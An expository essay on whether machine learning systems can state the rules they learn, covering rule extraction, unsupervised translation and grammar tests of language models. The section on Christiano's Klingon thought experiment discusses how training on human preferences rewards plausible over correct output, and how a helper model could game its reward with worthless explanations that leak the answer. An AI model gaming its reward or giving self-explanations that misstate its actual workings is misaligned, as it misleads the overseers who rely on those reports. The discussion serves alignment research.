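# Can machine learning systems state the rules they have learned, and can they be trusted if they cannot?

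## What it means to learn a rule and to state it

In machine learning, engineers build computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out the instructions. For example, a system that has processed enough text can translate French into English well enough for everyday use, and some systems have learned to do this from texts that nobody had paired with translations. No one gives such a system a grammar of either language. Its engineers know what text it learned from and can print the numbers inside it, often billions of them, but they cannot say what grammar it uses to translate.

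A rule is a general statement from which someone can work out the right output for new inputs. "To form the past tense, add -ed" is a rule, though it has exceptions. A system is opaque when its users can see its outputs but do not know how it produces them. They may try to obtain its rules by asking the system, examining its internals or fitting a formula to its behaviour, or they may rely on the system without knowing its rules. Judging either approach requires care with the phrase "the system has a rule", which can mean quite different things.

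### Learning without writing a rule down

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 chapter *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* describes a network that received the sounds of a verb's root and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Each input unit stood for a feature of the root's sound, and each output unit stood for a feature of the past tense's sound. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all the weights started at zero.

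Whether an output unit comes on depends on the weights from the active input units and on a threshold:

net input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

probability of coming on = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net input − threshold)/T))

Each *a* is 1 for an active input unit and 0 for an inactive one, each *w* is a weight, and *T* sets how random the responses are. Suppose that "walk" activates three input units, that the weights and the threshold are zero, and that *T* is 1. The output unit for the final "t" sound in "walked" then comes on half the time. When it fails to come on, the training procedure raises the three weights by a small amount, say 0.1, and lowers the threshold by the same amount. The next time "walk" is presented, the net input is 0.4 above the threshold, and the chance of a correct response is about 60 per cent. The procedure lowers the weights if a unit comes on when it should not, and changes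 nothing if the output is right.

"Talk" shares some sound features with "walk", so a correction for one verb helps with the other, and with verbs that were not in the training data. The network comes to behave in accordance with the regular rule, but the training procedure never formulates that rule. It only compares one output with one target and adjusts some weights. Current networks have many layers, and their training uses calculus to work out how much to change each weight, but it still repeats the same cycle of error and adjustment many times. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is trained this way to predict the next piece of text.

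Rumelhart and McClelland borrowed a comparison with the honeycomb. Balls of wax pressed together settle into a regular pattern that a rule can describe, though the wax contains no statement of that rule. Nobody writes a rule into a trained network either, but the adjustments made during training might still assemble something that works as one, so researchers have to check case by case.

### Programs whose rules people typed in

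Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast used rules that human specialists had supplied. For MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, a doctor would explain a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer would turn it into code. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. One of them, RULE036, applies when an organism is gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen. There is then "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

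A physician could type WHY to find out why MYCIN was asking a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, with three conditions already established and one still open. The physician can then type HOW to learn where an established condition came from. For the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question. These explanations were fairly simple to build because the programmers had made every rule from a stock of 60 components, each with an English template, and the program kept a record of which rules it had tried.

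Even this openness had limits. MYCIN could print a rule but could not explain why the rule was true. It also could not read the code that decided which rules to try; Scott and colleagues explain that programmers had built knowledge of that code into the explanation routines by hand. The method also captured only what experts could put into words. Van Melle listed expressing medical knowledge as rules among the difficulties, though some of the experts felt that doing so had made their own decisions more consistent.

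### Three senses of having a rule

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished rules that *fit* a speaker's behavior from rules that *guide* it. He imagined two English grammars, one in the old Latin style and one streamlined, that count exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys in one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys in another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, since both describe it truly, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but on Quine's view neither guides them, because a rule guides only speakers who know it and can state it.

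Quine described a third position between fitting and guiding, which he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky and viewed with suspicion. On this view, native speakers follow one particular grammar that is somehow in their minds, though they cannot say what it is. Applied to machines, these positions give three claims that should be distinguished.

- The system's behaviour fits the rule.
- Something inside the system represents the rule and helps to produce the behaviour.
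- The system can state the rule.

All three claims were true of MYCIN for RULE036. Only the claim about behaviour was true of the past-tense network, if its builders were right. A language model can print a correct rule and behave as the rule requires even though the rule plays no part in producing the behaviour, a combination Quine did not consider.

Behaviour alone does not settle the middle claim. The psychologist Jean Berko found that children who learn an invented verb, "rick", will say "ricked", and she argued that this shows unconscious knowledge of a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland replied with a mechanism that could produce such regular behaviour and in which, they maintained, no rule was written. Quine objected that if two grammars permit the same sentences, no list of permitted sentences can show which of them a speaker is using. He allowed that other dispositions might, such as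 a readiness to transform a sentence in some ways and not others. With a network, an investigator can also gather evidence by reading its internal numbers, altering them and running it again.

### Asking for a rule and extracting one

Articulation is a system's own statement, in words, of the rule it follows. MYCIN's articulations came directly from the stored rules it used. A language model answers "what rule are you using?" by generating text as it would for any other question, and nothing in that process ensures that the answer matches what the model does. Quine raised a related worry about simply asking native speakers how a sentence divides into parts. Linguists had no test for what the question meant, so uniform answers might reveal a shared grammar or merely a shared way of using the word "part".

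In extraction, someone or something outside the system recovers the rule. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the practice to the late 1980s, when Stephen Gallant published a routine for drawing logical rules out of a simple network. Some later methods examine the network's internal structure and derive rules unit by unit. Others use only its inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik introduced a program of the second kind, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN generates cases, runs them through the network and builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that imitates the results.

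### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Take a mail filter that marks messages as fraudulent or harmless. On 1,000 test messages it is right 950 times, so its *accuracy* is 95 per cent. Someone proposes that it follows the rule "mark a message as fraudulent if it contains the word *invoice*", and this rule gives the same verdict as the filter on 970 of the messages. The rule's *fidelity* to the filter is then 97 per cent. In Zhou's definitions the two measures differ only in what the rule has to match:

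fidelity of the rule = 1 − Prob(rule's output ≠ network's output)

accuracy of the rule = 1 − Prob(rule's output ≠ correct output)

We cannot tell from these figures exactly how accurate the rule is. It is right 980 times if all 30 disagreements fall on messages that the filter got wrong, but only 920 times if they all fall on messages that the filter got right.

Raising one measure can lower the other, because a rule with perfect fidelity has to repeat all 50 of the filter's mistakes. Zhou concluded that researchers had been mixing up two aims. Those who want a readable substitute for the network should pursue accuracy and ignore fidelity, while those who want to know how the network works need a rule that matches it even when the network is wrong.

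Craven and Shavlik's results show how much the accuracy of extracted trees can differ from their fidelity, the rate at which they agree with the networks. On a set of heart-disease records, the networks were right on 84.5 per cent of test cases and the trees on 81.8 per cent, with a fidelity of 94.1 per cent. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the trees were mediocre descriptions of the networks, agreeing with them on 85.7 per cent of cases, though they were right on 87.6 per cent. Since each case had only two possible answers, the trees must have avoided more than half of the networks' mistakes and made many of their own.

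A *faithful* explanation identifies what produced the output, which can't be measured by counting agreements. Suppose that the filter responds to attached files and not to the word "invoice", but that the two nearly always occur together in the test messages. The rule still has 97 per cent fidelity, but it is a false account of the filter. Deleting the word while keeping the attachment would show this, because the filter would still classify the message the same way. Quine's schoolboys are an extreme case, since both grammars have perfect fidelity to every boy's English but only one is a faithful explanation for each boy.

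### Rules that agree on every test

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained a recurrent network to recognise simple email addresses. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. The definition of a simple email address matched the network's answers on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. The researchers then found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which has an @ sign.

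Random testing would probably have missed the difference. Weiss and colleagues' search found each of these strings within seconds, while random sampling found no new discrepancy in 400 seconds. They reported that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

### Recovering an automaton by querying

They were looking for a finite automaton, about the simplest machine that can represent a rule over strings. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each letter, and it accepts a string if the last letter leaves the automaton in an accepting state. Their method adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on answers to two kinds of query: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct, with a counterexample if it is not.

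For example, a recurrent network might have learned to accept strings of *a*'s and *b*'s with an even number of *a*'s. L* starts from the empty string and extends it one letter at a time.

| String fed to the network | Output | What L* provisionally infers |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | The start state, call it Even, is accepting |
| a | reject | There is another state, Odd, and *a* leads to it from Even |
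| b | accept | *b* leads from Even back to Even |
| aa | accept | *a* leads from Odd to Even |
| ab | reject | *b* leads from Odd back to Odd |

The network's outputs on five strings are enough to build a complete automaton with two states, in which *a* switches between the states and *b* changes nothing. In words, the rule is "accept if the number of *a*'s is even". But a network that followed this rule for strings of up to thirty letters and accepted every longer string would have given the same five outputs, so the second query has to test whether the automaton matches the network.

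Nobody can run every possible string through the network, so Weiss and colleagues looked at its internal states instead. They group the states into regions, starting with a single region in the simplest version, and trace the regions and the automaton in parallel. In the example, a conflict appears immediately because the empty string and "a" fall in the same region but reach different states in the automaton. The program runs both strings through the network, which accepts one and rejects the other. The automaton was right and the region was too coarse, so the program splits the region. If the network had contradicted the automaton, the program would have returned the string to L* as a counterexample. The process stops when the regions and the automaton match. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the automaton is correct.

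The researchers tested the extraction method on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s long used as benchmarks. One of them, for example, allows only strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven, each in under two seconds. In 54 further trials with random automata, it recovered the exact target language 36 times.

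Earlier methods had worked poorly on networks of this size. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the range of each number in a network's state into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a possible state of the automaton. This worked for their networks, which had eight such numbers. When Weiss and colleagues tried it on theirs, even two intervals per number produced 2⁵⁰ combinations for the smallest network, and after 1,000 seconds the automata were incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states. The newer method works poorly on networks that have learned something messy. After about three minutes on the email network, it had proposed a 134-state automaton that did little better than guessing on the training strings.

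Language models are now mostly transformers, which process the symbols of a text in parallel and do not carry a single state from one symbol to the next. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) survey much recent theory on what transformers can compute, but still call the understanding of their capability "meager". *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formally translates the transformers behind language models into automata whose transitions carry numerical weights. The translation faces a computational barrier for practical models, and the paper argues that any method for capturing a transformer's behaviour over a realistic vocabulary will face the same trade-off.

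Attempts to extract rules have had more success with smaller networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short programs, written in a language designed to mirror a transformer's operations, from networks trained on one artificial task each. Networks that also handled longer inputs than they were trained on often implemented such a program. A language model learns many tasks at once and might contain separate small programs for them, but the paper leaves testing this to future research.

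## Translation learned from unpaired texts

Most translation systems learn from paired sentences, such as a French sentence and a person's English translation of it. They need millions of pairs to work well, and most language combinations don't have that many. In 2017 two research groups showed that a neural network can also learn from texts in two languages that are not translations of each other, such as French news articles and unrelated English ones. Nobody tells the network which French word goes with which English word. Training begins with single words and produces a rough dictionary, which the network uses as a starting point for learning to translate whole sentences.

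### Finding a dictionary by rotation

A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word appears. Training adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers, so "cat" ends up close to "dog" and far from "parliament". Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used vectors of 300 numbers, trained separately on each language's Wikipedia.

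Each vector can be treated as a point in space, so a language forms a cloud of points. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the clouds of different languages have similar shapes, even for distant languages such as English and Vietnamese. Their orientations usually differ, because nothing in the separate training runs fixes them. Rotating the French cloud to line up with the English one would place each French word near its translation.

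Mikolov's group found such a mapping with the help of 5,000 known word pairs. Let the columns of a matrix X be the French vectors, and the columns of Y the English vectors in the same order. The best mapping is then

W* = the matrix W for which ‖WX − Y‖ is smallest

where ‖…‖ means squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root. Later researchers got better results by allowing only rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between words unchanged. This version has an exact solution:

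W* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

The decomposition breaks a matrix into a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), a stretch (Σ) and another rotation or reflection (U). Leaving out the stretch gives the best fit.

Here is an example with two numbers per word instead of 300.

| French word | Vector | English word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat | (3, 0) | cat | (0, 3) |
| chien | (2, 1) | dog | (−1, 2) |
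| pain | (−1, 1) | bread | (−1, −1) |

A 90-degree anticlockwise turn moves any point (x, y) to (−y, x), which puts all three French words exactly on their translations. The sum of the squared distances is then 0, compared with 32 if the French cloud stays where it is, 32 after a half-turn and 64 after a 90-degree clockwise turn. The formula gives the same anticlockwise turn, since YXᵀ has the rows (−1, −2) and (14, 1), and UVᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The rotation also works for words outside the dictionary. If "chaton" has the vector (3, 1), the rotation moves it to (−1, 3), and the program looks for the nearest English word, which should be "kitten".

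Conneau and colleagues found W without any known pairs. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to guess whether a vector came from the rotated French cloud or the English one. Training alternated between improving these guesses and adjusting W to make the guesses worse. Once the discriminator could no longer separate the clouds, W mapped the French cloud roughly onto the English one. The researchers then picked frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated them as a dictionary and applied the exact formula.

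Some words, which the researchers call hubs, lie close to a great many others and would turn up as the translation of far too many words. To correct for this, the program reduces the similarity score of words in crowded regions:

corrected similarity = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and r is a word's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other language. On an English–Italian test, this method translated 66.2 per cent of words correctly, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best method that used known pairs.

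### When several rotations fit

The toy example has only one solution because its three points are at different distances from the centre. Suppose the French cloud consists of "nord" at (0, 1), "est" at (1, 0), "sud" at (0, −1) and "ouest" at (−1, 0), and their English translations are at the same positions. Leaving the French cloud alone gives the correct dictionary, but turning it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees also puts every French point exactly on an English one. Without known pairs, there is no way to tell from the two clouds which rotation is correct.

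After the 90-degree anticlockwise turn, "nord" becomes "west" and "est" becomes "north". The system would translate "le vent vient du nord" as "the wind comes from the west", which is grammatical but wrong. Translating it back would return the original French, because the reverse rotation undoes the mistake. Opposite directions would also remain opposite. Real clouds contain many thousands of words, and "north" probably occurs near "cold" more often than "west" does, so a complete symmetry is unlikely. A partial symmetry could still make the system swap words with similar uses.

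### From words to sentences

Replacing words one at a time leaves French word order in place and ignores context. Lample, Conneau and colleagues therefore used the dictionary only as a starting point in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017). Their system uses the same encoder and decoder networks for French and English. The encoder turns a sentence into a series of vectors, and the decoder turns such a series into a sentence in either language.

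Part of the training is denoising. The program takes a real sentence, such as "the black cat sleeps on the sofa", drops each word with a probability of 10 per cent and moves the others by up to three places. The result might be "black the cat on sleeps sofa". The program then trains the network to reproduce the original sentence, which gives it practice in putting English words in an English order. Without the noise, the network would mostly learn to copy its input.

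The other part is back-translation. The program translates a real English sentence into French using the current version of the system, which at first translates word by word. The French is poor, but the two sentences form a pair, and the program trains the network to recover the English from the French. The network is therefore always trained to produce sentences that people wrote, even though its input is machine-made. The program does the same starting from real French sentences. Each round improves the network, which then produces better pairs for the next round.

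Training minimises a sum, taken over both languages:

total loss = denoising error + back-translation error + language-detection term

The last term comes from another discriminator, which predicts the language of a sentence from the encoder's output. The term is large when the prediction is right, so training gradually makes the encoder's outputs for French and English alike, and the decoder can work from either. Lample and colleagues warned that this alone would not ensure a correct translation, since the decoder could still produce a valid English sentence with the wrong meaning. They relied on back-translation to reduce that risk.

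One example is a French caption about a woman with pink hair ("cheveux roses") speaking to a man. The word-by-word translation begins "a woman at hair roses". After one round of training, the system wrote "a woman at glasses dressed in black", which left out the hair. After three rounds, it wrote "a woman with pink hair dressed in black is talking to a man".

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues published a similar method the same year in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) and measured what each part contributed. They used BLEU, which scores how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations from 0 to 100. From French to English, word-by-word replacement scored 9.98, a system trained by denoising alone scored 7.28, and adding back-translation raised that system's score to 15.56. They argued that back-translation without denoising would also fail, because the first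 translations would be meaningless and the network would learn to ignore its input and write likely English sentences.

### The scores from 2017 to 2021

Lample and colleagues tested their system on Multi30k, a set of image captions, and on news articles from WMT, an annual translation competition. They compared it with the same network trained on paired sentences.

| System | Test | BLEU without pairs | BLEU with pairs |
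|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues, 2017 | Multi30k, English to French | 32.8 | 56.8 |
| Lample and colleagues, 2017 | WMT, English to French | 15.1 | 28.0 |
| Artetxe and colleagues, 2017 | WMT, French to English | 15.6 | 20.5 |

On the news articles, training on about 15 million unpaired sentences in each language worked roughly as well as training on 100,000 paired ones. These comparisons also make the method look somewhat better than it was, because stronger supervised systems existed, such as Google's, which had scored 38.95 from English to French in 2016.

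Many of the mistranslations were fluent. One French sentence in the test set of Artetxe and colleagues compares the number of deaths in October with the figure for April 2008, when 1,073 people were killed. Their system kept April 2008 but turned October into May and 1,073 into 1,064, and an English reader would see nothing wrong with the result. Names of months occur in much the same contexts, as do numbers of similar size, so training does little to help the system tell them apart.

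By 2019 the gap had narrowed. In *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019) built a translation system from a table of matching phrases, which they derived from aligned vectors, and then trained neural networks on its output. They also used spelling to match phrases, because an earlier system had translated "Sunday Telegraph" as "The Times of London". From English to German the new system scored 22.5, half a point above the supervised winner of the 2014 competition. In the other directions it was about two points behind.

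In 2021 researchers at OpenAI started the cycle with rough translations from GPT-3, a large language model, instead of the aligned word vectors. GPT-3 had learned from web text, which includes bilingual pages, so this was a less strict test of learning from unpaired text.

The systems learned without paired sentences, but the researchers needed human translations to calculate all these BLEU scores. They could do this only because French, English and German have plenty of bilingual readers. During training, Lample and colleagues instead translated sentences into the other language and back, then compared the results with the originals. They used this comparison to decide when to stop training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with BLEU, but measuring that correlation required paired sentences. The comparison can also miss errors like the consistent swap in the compass example, which gets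 a perfect score.

### Where the method breaks down

Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, made the training texts for a system of the 2019 type less and less alike. They began with United Nations documents that professionals had translated into several languages.

| Training texts | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| UN sentences with their translations (supervised) | 29.9 | 26.9 |
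| The same documents, treated as two unrelated piles | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| UN documents, with different sentences in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in one language, English web pages in the other | 3.9 | 0.7 |

The small drops in the second and third rows are encouraging for the method. The collapse in the last row came from combining the two sources, since systems trained on web pages in both languages scored 22.4 from French and 13.8 from Russian. The system scored 0.2 on Sinhala and 0.4 on Nepali, which have little paired text and only poor-quality unpaired text.

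The results also depended heavily on chance when the sources differed. The researchers ran the dictionary stage ten times on the mixed French–English texts. In five runs fewer than 0.1 per cent of the words were right, while in the other five more than 15 per cent were. In a separate run of the whole system, about 17 per cent of the dictionary was right and the BLEU score was 17.4, compared with 3.9 in the table.

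Marchisio and colleagues think that the clouds in these cases no longer have the same shape. The word "resolution" has different neighbours in UN documents and on web pages about televisions, so no rotation can align all the neighbours. The method therefore works best for major languages with similar texts, where translators need it least. Marchisio and colleagues did note better results on Sinhala and Nepali from a different approach, which first trains one network on text in many languages.

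### How language models translate now

General language models can translate between major languages, but their training data usually includes bilingual documents, dictionaries and grammar books, so this ability is little evidence that translation can be learned from unpaired text. Researchers cannot easily test the question on these languages, because removing every bilingual passage from so much text is impractical.

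Because a language model can also summarise or chat, it may fail to translate at all. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) searches for features that start translation in a language model. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something identifiable. The paper checks for passages left in the original language and for needless repetition, and it counts any failure to follow the instruction to translate as a kind of hallucination.

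A developer can also put a grammar book into the model's input. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) does this for Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri did the same translation task from English, using only a grammar, its example sentences and a dictionary. If the linguist does better than the model, the researchers can infer that the model doesn't make full use of the grammar.

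### Where the grammar is

The systems trained on unpaired text had no such book. Artetxe and colleagues' 2017 system still translated "l'aéroport international de Los Angeles" as "Los Angeles International Airport", with the words in English order. It also translated "a eu lieu", literally "has had place", as "occurred". Its behaviour fits many rules of French and English grammar.

Those rules are not written down anywhere in the system. Anyone can print the 90,000 numbers in the word map W and use them to translate a new word, but W contains no statement about nouns or verbs. Word order depends on the weights of the encoder and decoder, and these BLEU scores do not show whether any part of the networks represents a rule such as "put the adjective before the noun". The system cannot state such a rule because it can only output translations. A language model can be asked for its rules, but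 its answer may not describe how it translates.

### English and Klingon

A bilingual reader can check a French translation even if the model cannot explain it. In 2020 the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a case without such readers. Suppose there is plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the language of an alien people in *Star Trek*, but none of the texts are translations of each other and nobody speaks both languages. Developers train one language model on all the text, and it becomes fluent in both languages.

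Christiano argued that this model has in some sense learned a great deal about English and Klingon, and so should be able to understand a sentence in one and express the idea in the other. But it has only been trained to predict the next word, and it isn't clear what further training would make it translate as well as it can. He thought the existing methods for unpaired text were impressive but inadequate. A user could not learn from them that a Klingon phrase is an idiom, or that a word refers to a small animal that might be something like a frog. He also saw no reason to believe they used everything the model had learned.

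Human feedback, the usual way to improve a language model's answers, is unreliable here because a person who knows no Klingon can prefer the more natural of two English translations but cannot tell which is correct. Training on those preferences therefore rewards plausibility. Artetxe and colleagues had a small problem of this kind in 2019, when they tuned their system partly on how natural its output was, as scored by a statistical model of the language. The system tended to insert needless symbols such as quotation marks, which fit the context and improved the score, until they added a penalty for length.

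Christiano also considered debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue before a human judge. Suppose one model claims "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims it means "minor success". The evidence is spread thinly over hundreds of passages, and to interpret any one of them the models must first agree on what the surrounding words mean. The models might also be unable to produce the evidence, just as a Spanish speaker can translate a word without being able to list all the sentences from which they learned its meaning. Christiano expected the same difficulty wherever a model has picked up intuitions that people lack, such as when it predicts that a business plan will make money but cannot explain why.

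He offered a "vague hope" that developers could train a helper model to explain Klingon phrases in English. A person would use the explanations to predict the next word of a Klingon text, and developers would reward helpers that led to better predictions. People could later use the best helper to judge translations.

One reader pointed out that the helper might produce a worthless explanation that still led to the right prediction. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the explanation could simply contain the answer, or it could say that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano had already acknowledged that the scheme would need some way to favour honest explanations over such tricks, and that nobody had a convincing one.

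Others thought the problem might be easier than Christiano suggested. One reader proposed having the two debating models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and letting a judge decide which was more useful on a random passage. Christiano replied that running many such debates would take too many resources and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows. He added that the best test of usefulness would be how well the dictionary helped someone predict the next word, so the proposal reduces to the helper. The same reader also suggested prompting the model with a sentence about researchers who had studied a Klingon phrase and concluded what it meant. Christiano answered that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude.

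A third suggestion was to train a translator to produce Klingon that would be an unsurprising continuation of earlier Klingon text. The person who suggested this thought it could work even from a poor start, but admitted that it would not make the system explain itself. I find this exchange the most telling because it separates getting a correct translation from getting the reasons for it, two problems that the Klingon case combines. Getting a correct translation depends on how often a wrong one can remain plausible across a whole body of text.

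### When plausibility is enough

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, studied that question mathematically, with sperm whales in mind. They define a correct translation as the one that a hypothetical mermaid, fluent in both English and whale communication, would give. The learner never meets the mermaid. It has a set of candidate translators, a collection of whale texts x₁, …, xₘ, and a function ρ that scores how plausible an English text is as a translation, which a language model might supply. It chooses the translator f that maximises

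ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

The error is the probability that the chosen translator and the mermaid disagree on a text.

Their simplest illustration uses Welsh. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans). The Welsh ones are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". There is only one good way to match the words so that the pattern of who eats whom fits. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so those two match. "Eog" appears with "siarc", so it must mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog".

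In the general version, English has words for n things and the other language has words for r of them. Each thing in English takes part in d facts on average, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages agree on the facts. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Collecting four times as many sentences halves the second term. More text does not change the first term, because that term reflects ambiguities like the one among the compass points. The first term falls when each thing takes part in more facts, so a richer language is easier to translate. Halving the agreement α makes the first term four times as large.

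A second model drops the assumption that sentences have parts. It relies on shared nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", which hardly anyone would say in any language. A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible text into nonsense, and the learner can then rule it out. The error here is at most a constant times

log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| is the number of texts in the source language and α is now the share of texts that are nonsense in both. The translator must be simple compared with the language, because a very large set of candidates is likely to include wrong ones that never produce nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

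These results answer part of Christiano's worry. Plausibility alone can lead to the correct translator, without anyone marking translations as right, if the language is rich enough and shares enough with English. But the proofs assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that ρ gives every correct translation a nonzero probability. They also don't account for the computation the search would take. The researchers tested the formulas only on small artificial languages and say that neither model is meant to describe natural language accurately. Nobody knows α for whales. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

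### Judging a translator without references

Evaluation methods designed to work without reference translations often still rely on people who can read the language. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) looks for warning signs of error in translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The signs require no reference translation, but the researchers used an existing English one to help calibrate them. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) samples the work of ten machine interpreters and checks its automated judgements against those of native speakers of Indonesian, Bengali, Korean and Arabic.

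No such speakers exist for whales. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that uses only the English output. The translator translates a conversation one turn at a time. The evaluator then compares the translated turns in their real order with the same turns shuffled, and records how often the real order makes more sense. A conversation of three turns has six possible orders, so if the translator were inventing a fluent sentence for each turn regardless of its meaning, the real order would make the most sense only about one time in six.

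In experiments on human languages with little data and on invented languages, the results of this test correlated highly with scores based on reference translations. Paradise and colleagues conclude that, for sufficiently complex languages, an evaluator may not need to interact with the animals or even observe what they are doing. The correlation can only be checked in languages that have reference translations, so applying the test to whales means assuming that the correlation also holds for whale communication.

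The test is good at catching invented sentences, which need not follow from one another. It is worse at catching a consistent mistake. If a translator swapped the compass points throughout, a question about the west wind would still come before its answer, and the real order would make as much sense as in a correct translation.

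## Asking language models for the grammar they use

A linguist can ask a language model whether a sentence is correct or what rule makes it correct, which was impossible with the systems trained on unpaired text. The linguist can also test the model's grammar without asking, by reading the probabilities it assigns to words. The two tests often give different estimates of how much grammar the model has learned.

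### One pair of sentences, two tests

Both tests use minimal pairs. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one detail, of which one is grammatical and the other is not:

- Many details remain to be worked out, but we will keep you advised.
- Many details remains to be worked out, but we will keep you advised.

A language model gives each word a probability that depends on the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, though in practice researchers add the logarithms:

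log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

"Many details" has the same probability in both sentences. Suppose the model then gives "remain" a probability of 3 per cent and "remains" 0.1 per cent, and that the rest of the sentence is twice as probable after "remain". The correct sentence is 60 times as probable as the incorrect one, and the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities, called the margin, is about 4.1. The model passes if the margin is above zero. In the other test, the researcher shows the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asks which is grammatically correct. Guessing gets half the pairs right in either test.

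A probable sentence need not be grammatical, which may seem to undermine the first test. "Many details remains to be worked out" may well be more probable than "Many walruses remain to be knighted", though only the second is grammatical. Some critics have argued that if probability revealed anything about grammar, grammatical sentences would all fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) reply that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. No threshold can work when the messages differ this much. The two sentences of a minimal pair have the same message, so a difference in their probabilities can be attributed to grammar.

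### Results in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran both tests on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages, including Gothic and Hittite. They used six families of models that anyone can download, and compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which has been trained further to be an assistant. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the largest model in each family got right, with every language counting equally.

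| Model | Base, by probability | Base, when asked | Post-trained, by probability | Post-trained, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3 | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| TinyAya | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Average | 81.9 | 70.1 | 78.3 | 69.6 |

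Chen and Jumelet subtract the last column from the one before it and call the result the "inarticulate gap". For Llama 3, the gap is 21.9 percentage points. Llama 3 gives the correct sentence the higher probability nearly four times in five, but its answers are only slightly better than guesses.

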